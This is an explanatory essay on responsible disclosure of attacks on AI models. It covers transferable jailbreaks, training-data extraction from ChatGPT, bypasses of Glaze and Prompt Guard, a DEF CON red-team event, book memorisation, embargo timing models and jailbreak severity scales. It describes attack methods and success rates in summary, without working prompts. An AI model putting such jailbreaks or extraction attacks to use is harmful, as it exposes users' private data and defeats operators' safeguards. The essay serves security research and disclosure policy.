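An attack transfers if it is built on one model and succeeds against another. A finder who has seen an attack transfer to a deployed system should tell the operator privately before publishing it. This applies even if the finder developed the attack entirely on a downloaded model, because the operator's users are just as exposed.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) created pieces of text that make chatbots comply with harmful requests. They developed them on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chatbots, then tested them on five commercial models with 388 harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests each model complied with.

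| Model | Plain request | With one attack text | With the best of several texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

Some of these figures need adjusting before comparison. GPT-4 complied with 8% of the requests without any attack, so the attack accounts for about 39 percentage points of its 47% rate. For PaLM 2, the team collected eight answers to each request and counted a success if any was harmful. If those answers were independent, the 36.1% success rate could correspond to a rate as low as 5.4% for a single answer, since $1-(1-0.054)^8\approx 36\%$.

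The team suspects that GPT-3.5 did badly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, and attacks tend to transfer well between a model and models trained to imitate it. That can't be the whole explanation, because attack texts built on Vicuna alone worked on Claude 1 for only 2.6% of requests, and adding Guanaco raised the figure to 37.6%. According to The New York Times' *Researchers Poke Holes in Safety Controls of ChatGPT and Other Chatbots* (2023), the researchers were surprised that their methods worked on closed systems.

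#### Testing for transfer

Even specialists are bad at predicting whether an attack on open models will also work on a deployed system, so a finder should normally test this when the attack has worked on at least two unrelated open models, the company's rules allow the test, and harmless requests can stand in for dangerous ones. The result can depend on how the finder accesses the model. In 2023, Claude's chat product appeared to screen requests before they reached the model, but its API did not.

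As with retesting a fix, a few failures prove little. The attack on Claude 2 succeeded on about eight of the 388 requests, and 20 tries would probably have missed it. If $n$ independent tries all fail, the highest success rate still compatible with that result, at the usual 95% level, is

$$1-0.05^{1/n},$$

which is about 14% for 20 tries and 3% for 100. "It did not transfer in 20 tries" is an honest statement, and "it does not transfer" is not.

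A finder who only suspects that an attack works on a deployed product is justified in notifying the company privately if two conditions hold. The finder must be able to point to a specific connection, for example that the product runs a fine-tuned copy of the broken model, and either the company forbids testing or the test could hurt someone. The finder should say in the notice that nobody has tried the attack on the product. Without such a connection, telling every AI company that its models might be affected only adds to the reports that staff have to sort.

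#### What notice achieved in 2023

Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, though their paper mentions no agreed embargo. They then released the method and code in full. On the project's website, they argue that the techniques were simple, that similar ones had already appeared in print, and that any dedicated team would have found them. Because people were already sharing handmade jailbreaks widely, they considered the added harm small for now, but expected it to grow as language models began to act on their own.

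The notice let companies block the exact texts in the paper but little else. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, told Wired that it gave the companies no time to block such attacks in general. He supplied new texts that still worked on ChatGPT and Bard and said, "We have thousands of these" (as retold in Fast Company Middle East). A longer embargo would probably not have changed this, because nobody knew how to repair the underlying weakness. Advance notice was still worth giving, because it was little trouble for the researchers and without it anyone could have copied a working text from the paper on the day it appeared.

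A researcher can manage writing to four companies, but a coordinator can take over when there are more. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) is a single public notice, dated 25 April, about two jailbreaks that worked on several AI services. It covers all the services under one reference number, whereas separate reports would have left each company to treat the problem as its own.

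#### A shared weakness that needs a different attack

Language models memorise some of their training text, and an attacker can sometimes extract it, including private details. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested nine fully open models and found that between 0.16% and 1.44% of the models' output was memorised text. The same methods extracted almost nothing from ChatGPT, which looked about 50 times more private than any earlier model.

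ChatGPT was less resistant than it had appeared. The team found an attack specific to ChatGPT that made it emit training data 150 times more often, and they recovered over ten thousand memorised passages for 200 dollars. Some of the output contained real people's contact details. The attack did not work on any other commercial model they tried. A failed transfer test therefore shows only that a product resists that particular attack, and a different attack may still exploit the same weakness.

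*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a web page that accompanied the paper, gives the team's timeline. One member noticed odd behaviour on 11 July 2023, and on 31 July the team realised the output was training data. The team sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published 90 days later, on 28 November. It also sent early drafts to the makers of GPT-Neo, Falcon, RedPajama, Mistral and LLaMA, but mentions a disclosure period only for OpenAI.

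SC Media's *What can you get for $200?* reported that OpenAI had issued a patch. CPO Magazine noted that the company had made no public statement and that nobody outside it knew the extent of the patch. Nasr and colleagues had warned that a company can easily block one prompt, but the memorised text stays in the model, where a different prompt may reach it.

The embargo also kept less secret than it seemed to. In early August several other people independently came across the same odd behaviour, at least one of them in public, without realising that the output was training data. For most of the 90 days, the embargo mainly concealed what the behaviour meant. Anyone who worked that out could have used the attack at once, which is a good reason to agree in advance to publish early if someone does work it out.

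The results on open models did not need to wait for OpenAI. They involved older attacks that did not work on ChatGPT, so publishing them in September would have revealed little that could be used against it. Zou and colleagues did not have this option, because the same text broke both Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Before splitting a finding, a finder should ask whether a competent reader could use the public part against the product right away. If so, the finder can publish the success rate on the open model but has to withhold the working inputs until the companies have had their notice.

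### When an open-weight model runs inside other people's products

If a weakness in an open-weight model puts product users at risk, the finder should privately tell the developer and the most exposed deployers, set one short deadline for all of them, and publish a warning when it passes, whether or not everyone has acted. Nobody can recall the model, and publication is the only way to reach deployers the finder could not identify.

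Each party can still do something, but no one can protect everybody.

| Who | What they can do | Who remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Release a corrected version and mark the old one as unsafe for certain uses | Everyone who keeps the old copy |
| Site that hosts the model | Put a warning on the model's page, or stop offering the old files | People who have already downloaded them |
| Deployer | Add a filter, cut the model's access to private data and tools, or replace the model | Users of other companies' products |
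| User | Switch the feature off, keep confidential material out of it, or ask the company which model it uses | Users who never hear of the problem |

Deployers can usually remedy a problem fastest, because they can add a filter or tighten a permission without a new model. The finder's report should therefore describe something a deployer can do that week, and not only fixes for the developer, such as retraining on cleaner data.

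A new version also needs testing before anyone calls it a fix. One way to reduce memorisation is to remove repeated passages from the training data. The makers of Pythia, a family of open research models, released versions with and without this step, and Nasr and colleagues tested both. The versions trained on the cleaned data produced slightly more memorised text. It made up 0.578% of the output, compared with 0.453%, for the 1.4-billion-parameter models, and 0.596%, compared with 0.548%, for the 6.9-billion-parameter models. Two pairs of models are too few to show that the method never works, but a developer who had announced the cleaned versions as a fix without testing them would have misled deployers who switched.

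Nasr and colleagues were right to write to the makers of the open models, who could at least change what they trained next. But a draft sent to the makers of GPT-Neo doesn't reach a company that downloaded the model two years earlier. If such a company ran the model on sensitive data, it had to learn of the danger from the published paper.

Sometimes even the developer no longer exists. Lent and colleagues discuss an imaginary medical implant whose manufacturer has closed while patients still carry the device. Researchers who find a weakness in it must choose between telling the patients, who have a right to know, and sparing them a worry they can do little about. Lent and colleagues suggest reporting the weakness only to an emergency response team or another trusted group when there is nobody to coordinate with and criminals would probably exploit a public report. The case for telling everyone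 is usually stronger for an abandoned language model, because a deployer can replace a model far more easily than a patient can replace an implant.

#### Finding the deployers

A few hours of searching will turn up many of them:

- The model's page on a hosting site often links to fine-tuned versions and to demonstrations that use the model.
- Public code that loads the model contains its exact name, which a code search will find.
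- Some companies name their models in product documentation, in privacy notices or on settings pages.
- The developer may know its largest users and can pass a message to them without revealing who they are.

If the search finds no one, the best-effort notice described for research models is enough. If it finds dozens, the finder has to choose, because each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Suppose that each company has a 3% chance of letting the details slip during the embargo. With 30 companies, the chance of at least one leak is

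$$1-0.97^{30}\approx 60\%.$$

The 3% is a made-up figure, but the result rises quickly for any plausible one. It makes sense to give the full attack to the developer and to the few deployers whose users have the most to lose, such as a hospital or a bank. The other deployers can receive a description of the risk and the recommended filter, without the working inputs. Anyone who sends these reports through FLARE-AI should therefore prepare two versions.

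### When a research defence or safety filter has real users

An academic defence is a research artefact until people take risks because they trust it. After that, a finder who breaks it has to consider whether an early warning would help its users more than the result would help attackers. The answer depends heavily on whether an update can protect what users have already exposed.

Glaze, a free tool from the University of Chicago, makes small changes to a picture that are meant to stop image generators from learning the artist's style. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Robert Hönig and colleagues reported that low-effort, widely available techniques defeat Glaze and similar tools, which people had downloaded millions of times, and warned that the tools gave artists a false sense of security. Glaze's makers responded with a stronger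 version. They defended the tool, which they had never claimed was a permanent cure, as a way to make imitation harder.

The argument for early publication is that a posted picture can't be updated. An imitator can save it today and strip the protection next year, so a better version of Glaze helps only with pictures the artist hasn't posted yet. An artist who posts two pictures a week would post about 26 more during a 90-day embargo, believing each was safe. An artist who knew the protection could be removed might post smaller copies or keep their best work offline.

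There is also a case for waiting to publish, because old pictures can't be protected again. Publishing a working method exposes all of them at once, and many would-be imitators lack the skill to find the method themselves. Even partial protection has some value, because it can stop these less skilled imitators.

The dispute therefore depends on how many imitators would have found the method without help. Many probably would have, since the techniques were simple and already available, and those were the imitators most determined to copy. An early warning served artists better, but they needed the conclusion much more than the method. A finder in the same position could tell the tool's makers first, publish the measured failure a few weeks later and release the code last.

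Prompt Guard is a simpler case. Meta released this small open classifier in July 2024 to flag jailbreaks and prompt injections before they reach a language model. Within about a week, the security company Robust Intelligence reported that a trivial change to the input got past it almost every time. Prompt Guard's users were developers, and the classifier examines each message separately, so a developer who added a second check was safer immediately. Developers therefore had much more to gain from a fix than artists did, which argues for a short embargo while somebody prepares a workaround. A long embargo would have been pointless because attackers were likely to find such a simple bypass, and Meta had no complete list of the people who had downloaded the classifier and needed to know.

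### When an open research model has a developer who takes reports

When a research model's developer wants to hear about failures and will act on them, the finder should report through the developer's channel, ask for a correction to the model's documentation, and publish the measurement on the usual schedule. The developer can correct the model card in an afternoon, and new deployers look there first.

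In August 2024, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publicly tried the flaw-reporting process that Cattell and colleagues had proposed. The planned trial was the second Generative Red Team event, held at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event. The target was OLMo, Ai2's very open language model, together with WildGuard, a separate open classifier meant to stop harmful requests and answers.

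The organisers wrote a model card with deliberately unachievable claims. They claimed that OLMo suited every common use of a language model and that WildGuard kept harmful uses out. Participants had to show that the card was wrong. A panel from Ai2 and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged each report on whether the problem was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the card. In two days, 495 people produced 200 reports and earned $7,400 from a $10,000 prize fund.

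#### How the panel judged evidence

The panel wanted proof of a systematic failure, but McGregor and colleagues describe no numerical threshold or significance test. They compare each decision to a small peer review. Most reports went back to their senders at the first stage, usually because they showed only a single example of a well-known kind of failure. When a system answers partly at random, one bad answer may be due to a wider problem or just to chance.

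The software recorded every prompt and answer, so a participant could not submit 12 harmful prompts that got past the filter and hide another 288 that the filter stopped. However, a log can't correct for a participant's choice of prompts. Someone who tries 300 variations of one trick learns a lot about that trick but almost nothing about the filter's overall failure rate.

Participants also had no tool for labelling answers as harmful or harmless, and had to explain their judgements in free text. McGregor and colleagues consider such a tool the most valuable improvement they could make. The labels would not settle every case, because whether an answer is harmful can depend on what the user intends, and a picture that is taboo in one country may be celebrated in another.

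#### Payments

The organisers had to change the payments during the event. One security engineer kept submitting single jailbreaks and grew frustrated as the panel rejected them. On the first day the panel introduced a small award of 50 dollars for an interesting single prompt, compared with 500 dollars for a systematic failure. Participants responded by mass-producing jailbreaks, and by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying 50 dollars for them. The engineer complained again, then learned to show systematic failures and won 500 dollars twice, plus a bonus of 1,000 dollars for the best body of work. He earned 2,350 dollars in total. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the small early awards and would not have improved without the stricter rule that followed. They recommend paying for single examples, with a limit.

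#### Changes to the model card

Another participant, a policy researcher, read the card's broad claim as endorsing the model's use for legal advice, and showed that OLMo readily gave such advice, some of it made up. The panel changed the card to rule out this use. Ai2 already had a separate document that ruled it out, but participants had not received it, and a company in a hurry might well have missed it too.

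The correction changed the model card but not the model, so anyone who ignores the card can still ask OLMo for legal advice. McGregor and colleagues claim only that the correction protects responsible users. They also question the practice of declaring a model suitable for every use and then excluding uses one at a time as they fail. A card that lists the tested uses and treats the rest as unsupported would give deployers more guidance. McGregor and colleagues expect the best cards to combine the two approaches.

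The exercise also showed why a finder should report how the parts of a system fit together. While processing the reports, the panel found that WildGuard's set-up was more permissive than expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, but OLMo did not always do so. A fixed refusal would have blocked some of the jailbreaks. Many reports that seemed to be about WildGuard's accuracy were therefore partly about how it was connected to OLMo, and a deployer who connected the two models differently might not have had the weakness. Participants couldn't see the set-up, just as outsiders usually can't with a commercial product.

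The exercise was fast and unusually open compared with most corporate programmes, and Ai2 kept the jailbreaks for use in the next versions of both models. It was a weaker test of the appeals process that Cattell and colleagues had wanted, because the developer's side still made the decisions, although volunteers helped participants argue their cases. The organisers also did not settle how soon a developer should publish flaws of this kind, since publication helps users avoid them but also helps attackers exploit them.

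### Splitting one finding: memorised books

Two studies with several authors in common measured how much of certain books language models had memorised. The researchers published their results on open-weight models without an embargo, but gave the companies behind four commercial models 90 days' notice. They did not plan the two disclosures together, since the work on commercial models grew out of the earlier results, but a finder who has results for both kinds of model at once can follow the same timetable.

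For the public half, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, a token being a word or part of one. They then calculated the probability that a model, given the first 50 tokens $z_1,\dots,z_{50}$, would produce the next 50 exactly:

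$$p=\prod_{t=51}^{100}\Pr(z_t\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}).$$

A passage counted as extracted if $p$ was at least 0.1%, or one try in a thousand. To reach that threshold, a model must give the correct token a probability of about 87% on average across fifty consecutive tokens. If the passage is at all original, this almost always means that the model has memorised it.

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. However, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, and the team got a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter book by prompting it with a few words. Anyone with the weights can repeat the calculation, which takes one pass through the model for each passage and does not depend on chance.

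In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) could not use that method on commercial models, because they could see only the models' answers, not the probabilities behind them. They instead measured how much of a book appeared in a model's output in long, nearly word-for-word stretches. For *Harry Potter*, the share was 95.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% with Grok 3 and 4.0% with GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok produced the text without a jailbreak, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after one. The jailbreak took 258 attempts on Claude and 5,179 on GPT-4.1. These are single runs with different settings, and the team warns against using them to rank the companies. Most of the team's experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

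| Date | Route | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Public | Cooper and colleagues publish the results for 14 open-weight models |
| August 2025 | Private | The team discovers that its procedure works on commercial models |
| 9 September 2025 | Private | It notifies Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and promises to wait 90 days |
| 29 November 2025 | Private | It observes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is no longer available in Claude's own interface |
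| 9 December 2025 | Private | The waiting period ends, and the procedure still works on some of the systems |
| January 2026 | Public | Ahmed and colleagues publish the results for the commercial models |

Early publication gave other researchers and the courts the open-weight results eight months sooner than a joint embargo would have. But the results also showed which books a model was likely to have memorised, and Ahmed and colleagues used them to choose which books to try. Since Gemini and Grok needed no jailbreak, a curious reader could have made the same discovery in June. A finder who already knew that the commercial models were affected should therefore have published the open-weight figures without the list of the most memorised books, and added the list in January.

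The private disclosure achieved less than the public one. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report, and xAI is not listed as having done so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disappeared from one interface, but that may have been the routine retirement of an old model, so it doesn't show that the problem was fixed.

Publishing in January was nevertheless reasonable. The companies had received the full disclosure period, and further silence would have hurt mostly authors, who could not protect their books and did not know that they needed to. Judges in two American copyright cases had remarked that the plaintiffs brought no strong evidence of models reproducing their books, and the study supplied such evidence for other books. Ahmed and colleagues also limited what they released. The only full texts they published alongside the originals were of *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*,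 both out of copyright, so readers could check the method without receiving a pirated novel.

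## How much detail to publish, and when

Ahmed and colleagues published their measurements without the copyrighted text. Most finders can divide a result in a similar way, publishing some of it at once, holding some back until a fix arrives, and keeping the rest private for good.

### Five separate choices

| What the finder publishes | What defenders gain | What other researchers gain | What attackers gain |
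|---|---|---|---|
| That a weakness exists | A reason to add a second safeguard | A reason to doubt the model's claims | A hint about where to look |
| Its success rate | A way to judge how urgent it is | A figure to compare with other models | A way to judge whether the attack is worth trying |
| The class of attack | A way to look for the same weakness in their own systems | Something to explain and generalise | A starting point, and sometimes the whole attack |
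| Working inputs | A way to reproduce the failure and test a fix | Proof of the result | An attack they can use immediately |
| Code | A test for every new version | A way to repeat the work on other models | A supply of new inputs after the company blocks the old ones |

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) points out that different parts of a publication help different attackers. A publication matters most to people who are skilled enough to use it but could not have discovered its contents themselves. Code mostly helps unskilled attackers, because a good programmer can rebuild it from the paper, while a new idea mostly helps skilled attackers who had not thought of it.

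The table runs roughly from least to most dangerous, but the order can fail. For example, the Prompt Guard bypass was so simple that naming the class of attack amounted to publishing a working input. A finder can check for this by giving a colleague only the text meant for publication and asking them to produce a working attack by the end of the day, testing it on a private copy.

A finder can also share different parts of a finding with different people. Working inputs are most useful to developers because, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, brokered an agreement to share such information, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to use it more.

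### Why publication may help defenders less in AI

AI researchers argued about these choices in 2019, when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news. OpenAI called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from software security. Critics also drew on software security, arguing that criminals would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published it to show that withholding it was futile.

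Shevlane and Dafoe think that people on both sides of the debate relied too freely on comparisons with other fields. Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Flaws in other fields can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace every lock in the system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

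Their framework comes down to four questions.

How much to publish depends partly on whether attackers already know of the weakness. They may discover it themselves or learn of it from each other. A finder should consider the whole range of attackers, because an intelligence service might repeat research that a petty fraudster could not. The same question applies to defenders, as a company with a large research staff may learn little from the publication.

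How much detail to publish depends partly on whether attackers can use it. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money and expertise. Attackers can also use knowledge of a defence to get around it. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced the fake news generator Grover, reports that articles its own detector let through were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector was retrained on many of them.

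**Can anyone find a fix?** Criminals have used a cloned voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, which no software patch can change.

**Can the fix reach the people at risk?** A website's owner can change its code for every visitor at once, but changing how millions of people judge a phone call takes far longer and costs much more.

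Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. But they consider only security, and a publication that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worthwhile for its scientific or economic benefits.

### Testing the argument on three kinds of model

Their examples involve AI used against people. When somebody attacks an AI model instead, the weakness is in the model or the product around it, and someone may be able to repair it. The answers to the same four questions then depend on who runs the model.

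| Question | Research classifier | Hosted model | Widely copied open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do attackers already know? | Seldom, and they have little reason to care | Varies greatly between models | Often, because they can search on a private copy unnoticed |
| Can they use it? | Not without a product to attack | Yes, often by pasting in text | Yes, on any unprotected copy |
| Can anyone find a fix? | Researchers can build a better classifier | The company can usually block the particular attack | The developer can train a new version, and deployers can add filters |
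| Does the fix reach users? | There are no known users | Yes, almost immediately | Only where a deployer acts |
| What should the finder publish? | Everything, once checked | A warning and a success rate early, working inputs after the fix | A warning early, working inputs much later or never |

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives some idea of how easily attackers could find a weakness in a hosted model themselves. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI spent the equivalent of more than $14,200 and found none. That doesn't prove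 none exists, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

Attackers are also learning to use what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. A finder can't assume that dangerous people are unaware of this research or unable to apply it.

How much detail to publish about an attack on an open-weight model depends on who runs the copy under attack. Someone who wants harmful answers can download the model and train away its refusals. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) retrained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to write attack prompts in about ten hours on one graphics processor. A published jailbreak therefore adds little to what such a person can already do. A prompt injection is more dangerous to publish because it works against a copy that somebody else runs, with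 access to that person's files and accounts. Withholding the working inputs therefore protects people far more when the attack is a prompt injection than when it is a jailbreak.

Shevlane and Dafoe's pessimism about disclosure applies quite well to an open-weight model built into other people's products, but poorly to a hosted model, because a fix to a hosted model reaches every user almost at once.

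### The case for publishing more

Secrecy protects users, but it also keeps weak defences from being exposed. Nasr and colleagues could break most of the twelve defences they re-tested only because they knew enough about each one to adapt their attacks to it. Secrecy also makes results harder to replicate, as when MLCommons withheld prompts and code.

Users also make worse decisions when they don't know about a weakness, as artists who trusted Glaze may have done. FAR.AI's results show that a model's safety doesn't always depend on secrecy. The techniques that broke Grok and Gemini were already public, and other developers had defended against them. Another private report that the developer ignored would not have helped users of the weaker models, but publishing how much it takes to break each named model lets customers compare them and gives the slower companies a reason to catch up.

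These are strong arguments for publishing that a weakness exists, how often attacks on it succeed, and usually the class of attack. They are much weaker arguments for publishing working inputs before a hosted model is fixed. A customer can choose a safer model without seeing those inputs, and another researcher can usually wait a month to check them. The students who rebuilt GPT-2 showed that able programmers could do without OpenAI's files, but most fraudsters lack that skill, so withholding working inputs can still hinder them.

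### The questions from 2018

Brundage, Avin and colleagues raised many of these issues in their 2018 report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. In an appendix, they ask whether researchers should disclose weaknesses in AI systems the way security researchers do, and they break this into narrower questions.

| Question from 2018 | How far anyone has answered it |
|---|---|
| Will the security norm of private reporting extend to AI? | Partly. Many companies now accept reports, but many others still have no channel |
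| Should people presume AI systems vulnerable, so that private reports are unnecessary? | Disputed. The presumption is reasonable for models in general, but private reports have still led to repairs in particular products |
| Where do people use AI in safety-critical work? | Largely unanswered, because companies seldom say which models their products contain |
| What evidence should guide a disclosure policy? | Barely. FAR.AI's costs help, but they don't show how often two people find the same weakness |
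| Whom should a finder notify, and how long before publication? | Mostly answered for one company's hosted product, but not for a model with thousands of unknown deployers |
| What counts as a patch for an AI system? | Partly. A new filter can block a known attack, at the price of refusing more harmless requests |

The fourth question matters most for setting deadlines, because the value of an embargo depends on how soon somebody else will find the weakness.

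### When an embargo helps

An embargo hides an attack from people who would misuse it, but also from people who could protect themselves if warned. A simple model shows which effect is larger.

Suppose that a fix reaches users $F$ days after the report. Hostile outsiders would find the attack by themselves after $m$ days on average, with the same chance each day. If the finder stays silent until the fix, users have on average

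$$A=m\left(1-e^{-F/m}\right)$$

days before anybody attacks them, and are exposed for the remaining $F-A$ days. If the finder publishes everything at once, attackers have all $F$ days. Some users will act on the warning, however. If this prevents a share $w$ of the harm, the exposure is equivalent to $(1-w)F$ days. The embargo does less harm when

$$\frac{A}{F}>w.$$

In words, attackers must remain ignorant for a larger share of the embargo than the share of harm a warning would prevent.

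The table gives the expected exposure, in days, to a prompt injection against a company's email assistant. We assume that a public warning would prevent 20% of the harm, because some users would switch the assistant off.

| Average time before attackers find it | Time to fix | With an embargo | With immediate publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 30 days | 6.4 | 24 |
| 60 days | 90 days | 43.4 | 72 |
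| 10 days | 30 days | 20.5 | 24 |
| 10 days | 90 days | 80.0 | 72 |

The embargo is clearly worthwhile in the top row, but in the bottom row it does more harm than immediate publication would, because attackers will almost certainly find the weakness early while users still don't know about it.

The model slightly understates the benefit of embargoes because it treats one attacker who finds the weakness as no less dangerous than everyone who would read about it. It also understates the benefit of publication, because publicity may lead the company to repair the weakness sooner. If publication cut the repair time in the second row from 90 days to 50, exposure would fall to 40 days, slightly less than with the embargo. A deadline puts some of this pressure on the company without giving attackers the details.

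A finder can often do better than either column by warning the public immediately and withholding only the attack. In the top row, this would reduce exposure from 6.4 days to 5.1 if the warning didn't help attackers. It would still be worthwhile unless the warning shortened attackers' average search from 60 days to less than about 46. For example, the finder could write, "This assistant can leak email, so disconnect it from confidential accounts." Users could then protect themselves, and attackers would learn little about how to carry out the attack.

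This assumes that something changes on day $F$. A fix or filter is best, but a warning can be enough if it takes time to prepare, for instance because the finder has to trace the hospitals that use a model. If none of these is coming, the embargo only postpones the harm, and users lose time they could have used to protect themselves.

Finders can only guess at $m$, but evidence can improve the guess. The researcher who learned that he was the eleventh person in six weeks to report a flaw in an online shop should have assumed that $m$ was a few days. FAR.AI's costs suggest a similarly short time for Grok 4.5. An attacker can use any jailbreak that works, and can get another for $58 if one is under embargo. A long embargo on a single jailbreak is therefore of little use for such a model, though it could be very valuable for Fable 5.

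### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Developers have begun drafting scales to decide which jailbreaks need the most urgent response. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

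A grader gives each of four components a score from 0 to 3.

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gains nothing that existing models and tools don't already offer | The model is about as capable of cyberattacks as one without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target only | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
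| Ease of deployment | An expert must guide the model throughout | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes heavy spending, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two components measure severity, and the others measure likelihood. The scores add up to a rating from low to critical, although capability gain also limits how low or high that rating can be. A zero means that ordinary security practice is enough to deal with the jailbreak, not that developers should ignore it.

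Anthropic had published a similar draft, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, in July. Its four axes are capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. Its levels run from CJS-0 to CJS-4, each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, the grade is CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum of the scores sets a minimum level. Graders may raise the level, for example if nobody can repair the weakness soon, but they may not lower it.

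Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available on the day of grading. Its example is Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell that month, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but one that does so today scores zero because every scanner detects the vulnerability.

#### Scoring an invented case

Suppose a fixed piece of text makes a hosted model carry out one kind of forbidden cyber task against many targets. A novice can use the text but must check each result. Finding the text took three weeks and an ordinary paid account. Freely available models can carry out the task against the easier targets but not the harder ones.

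On the Forum's scale, this jailbreak might score 2 for gain, because it offers something new but less than a model without safeguards would. Its scope is 1, because it covers many targets but only one kind of task. Ease of deployment is 2, because novices can use it but the work is not fully automatic. Ease of discovery is 1, because finding it took three weeks of serious effort but no special access. The total is 6 out of 12. Scores between the end points are judgements, and another grader could reasonably differ by a point on any of them.

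If the finder publishes the text, ease of discovery rises to 3 and the total to 8, although the jailbreak has not changed. Anthropic ties discoverability to disclosure even more directly, scoring it zero when a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential. If freely available models could do every task when asked directly, capability gain would be zero on both scales, however easily the text spread.

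#### What the scales leave out

The most obvious gap is that both scales cover only cyberattacks. They leave out a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon and a failure that exposes private data without helping anyone attack a computer.

Both also largely ignore the product around the model. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the same jailbreak technique poses entirely different risks in a customer-service chatbot and in an agent with access to a company's live systems. Software security already has this problem with CVSS, because CVSS scores don't reflect whether attackers are exploiting a weakness. CISA has since stopped using them to set repair deadlines for US government agencies.

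The number of affected companies is also missing. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the scale used by the bug bounty programme 0DIN, bases 25% of its score on the share of companies affected and 15% on the share of models. In its example, a jailbreak that works on three of five companies' products and seven of ten models scores 6.95 out of 10. If it worked on only one company's products and two models, it would score 5.2. A finder deciding whether to involve a coordinator needs to know how many companies are affected more than how easily novices could use the attack.

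The moving baseline is sensible for deciding what to repair first, but it could let every developer cite another's poor safeguards as a reason not to improve its own. Once one capable model is easy to misuse, a jailbreak of any equally capable model adds little to what attackers can already do, so it scores lower. Developers also have an interest in low scores. By Anthropic's account, other models could do everything that the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do in June, so Anthropic's scale would put that bypass at CJS-0. This may well be correct, but an independent grader should decide.

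A total score is also a poor guide to how much to keep secret. Discoverability raises the total because a widely known jailbreak is more likely to cause harm, but it also leaves less to hide. Two jailbreaks can each score 2 for gain and 6 in total, one because it is powerful and obscure, the other because it is narrow and already on social media. The first deserves an embargo, while the second calls for an immediate public warning. A finder should therefore report the four component scores along with the total.

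### What conferences require

Much of this research appears at four conferences: USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) for computer security, NeurIPS for machine learning and ACL for language technology. Their organisers revise the rules regularly, so authors should read the call for the year they submit. The 2025 rules show how differently the fields approach disclosure.

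| Conference | What authors had to provide in 2025 | Rule on telling the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE S&P | A detailed account of the steps taken or planned for any vulnerability in a deployed system | Expected in nearly every case, normally 45 to 90 days before publication |
| USENIX Security | A discussion of ethics, and a statement on sharing code and data that justifies anything withheld | Part of the ethics discussion, with no fixed period |
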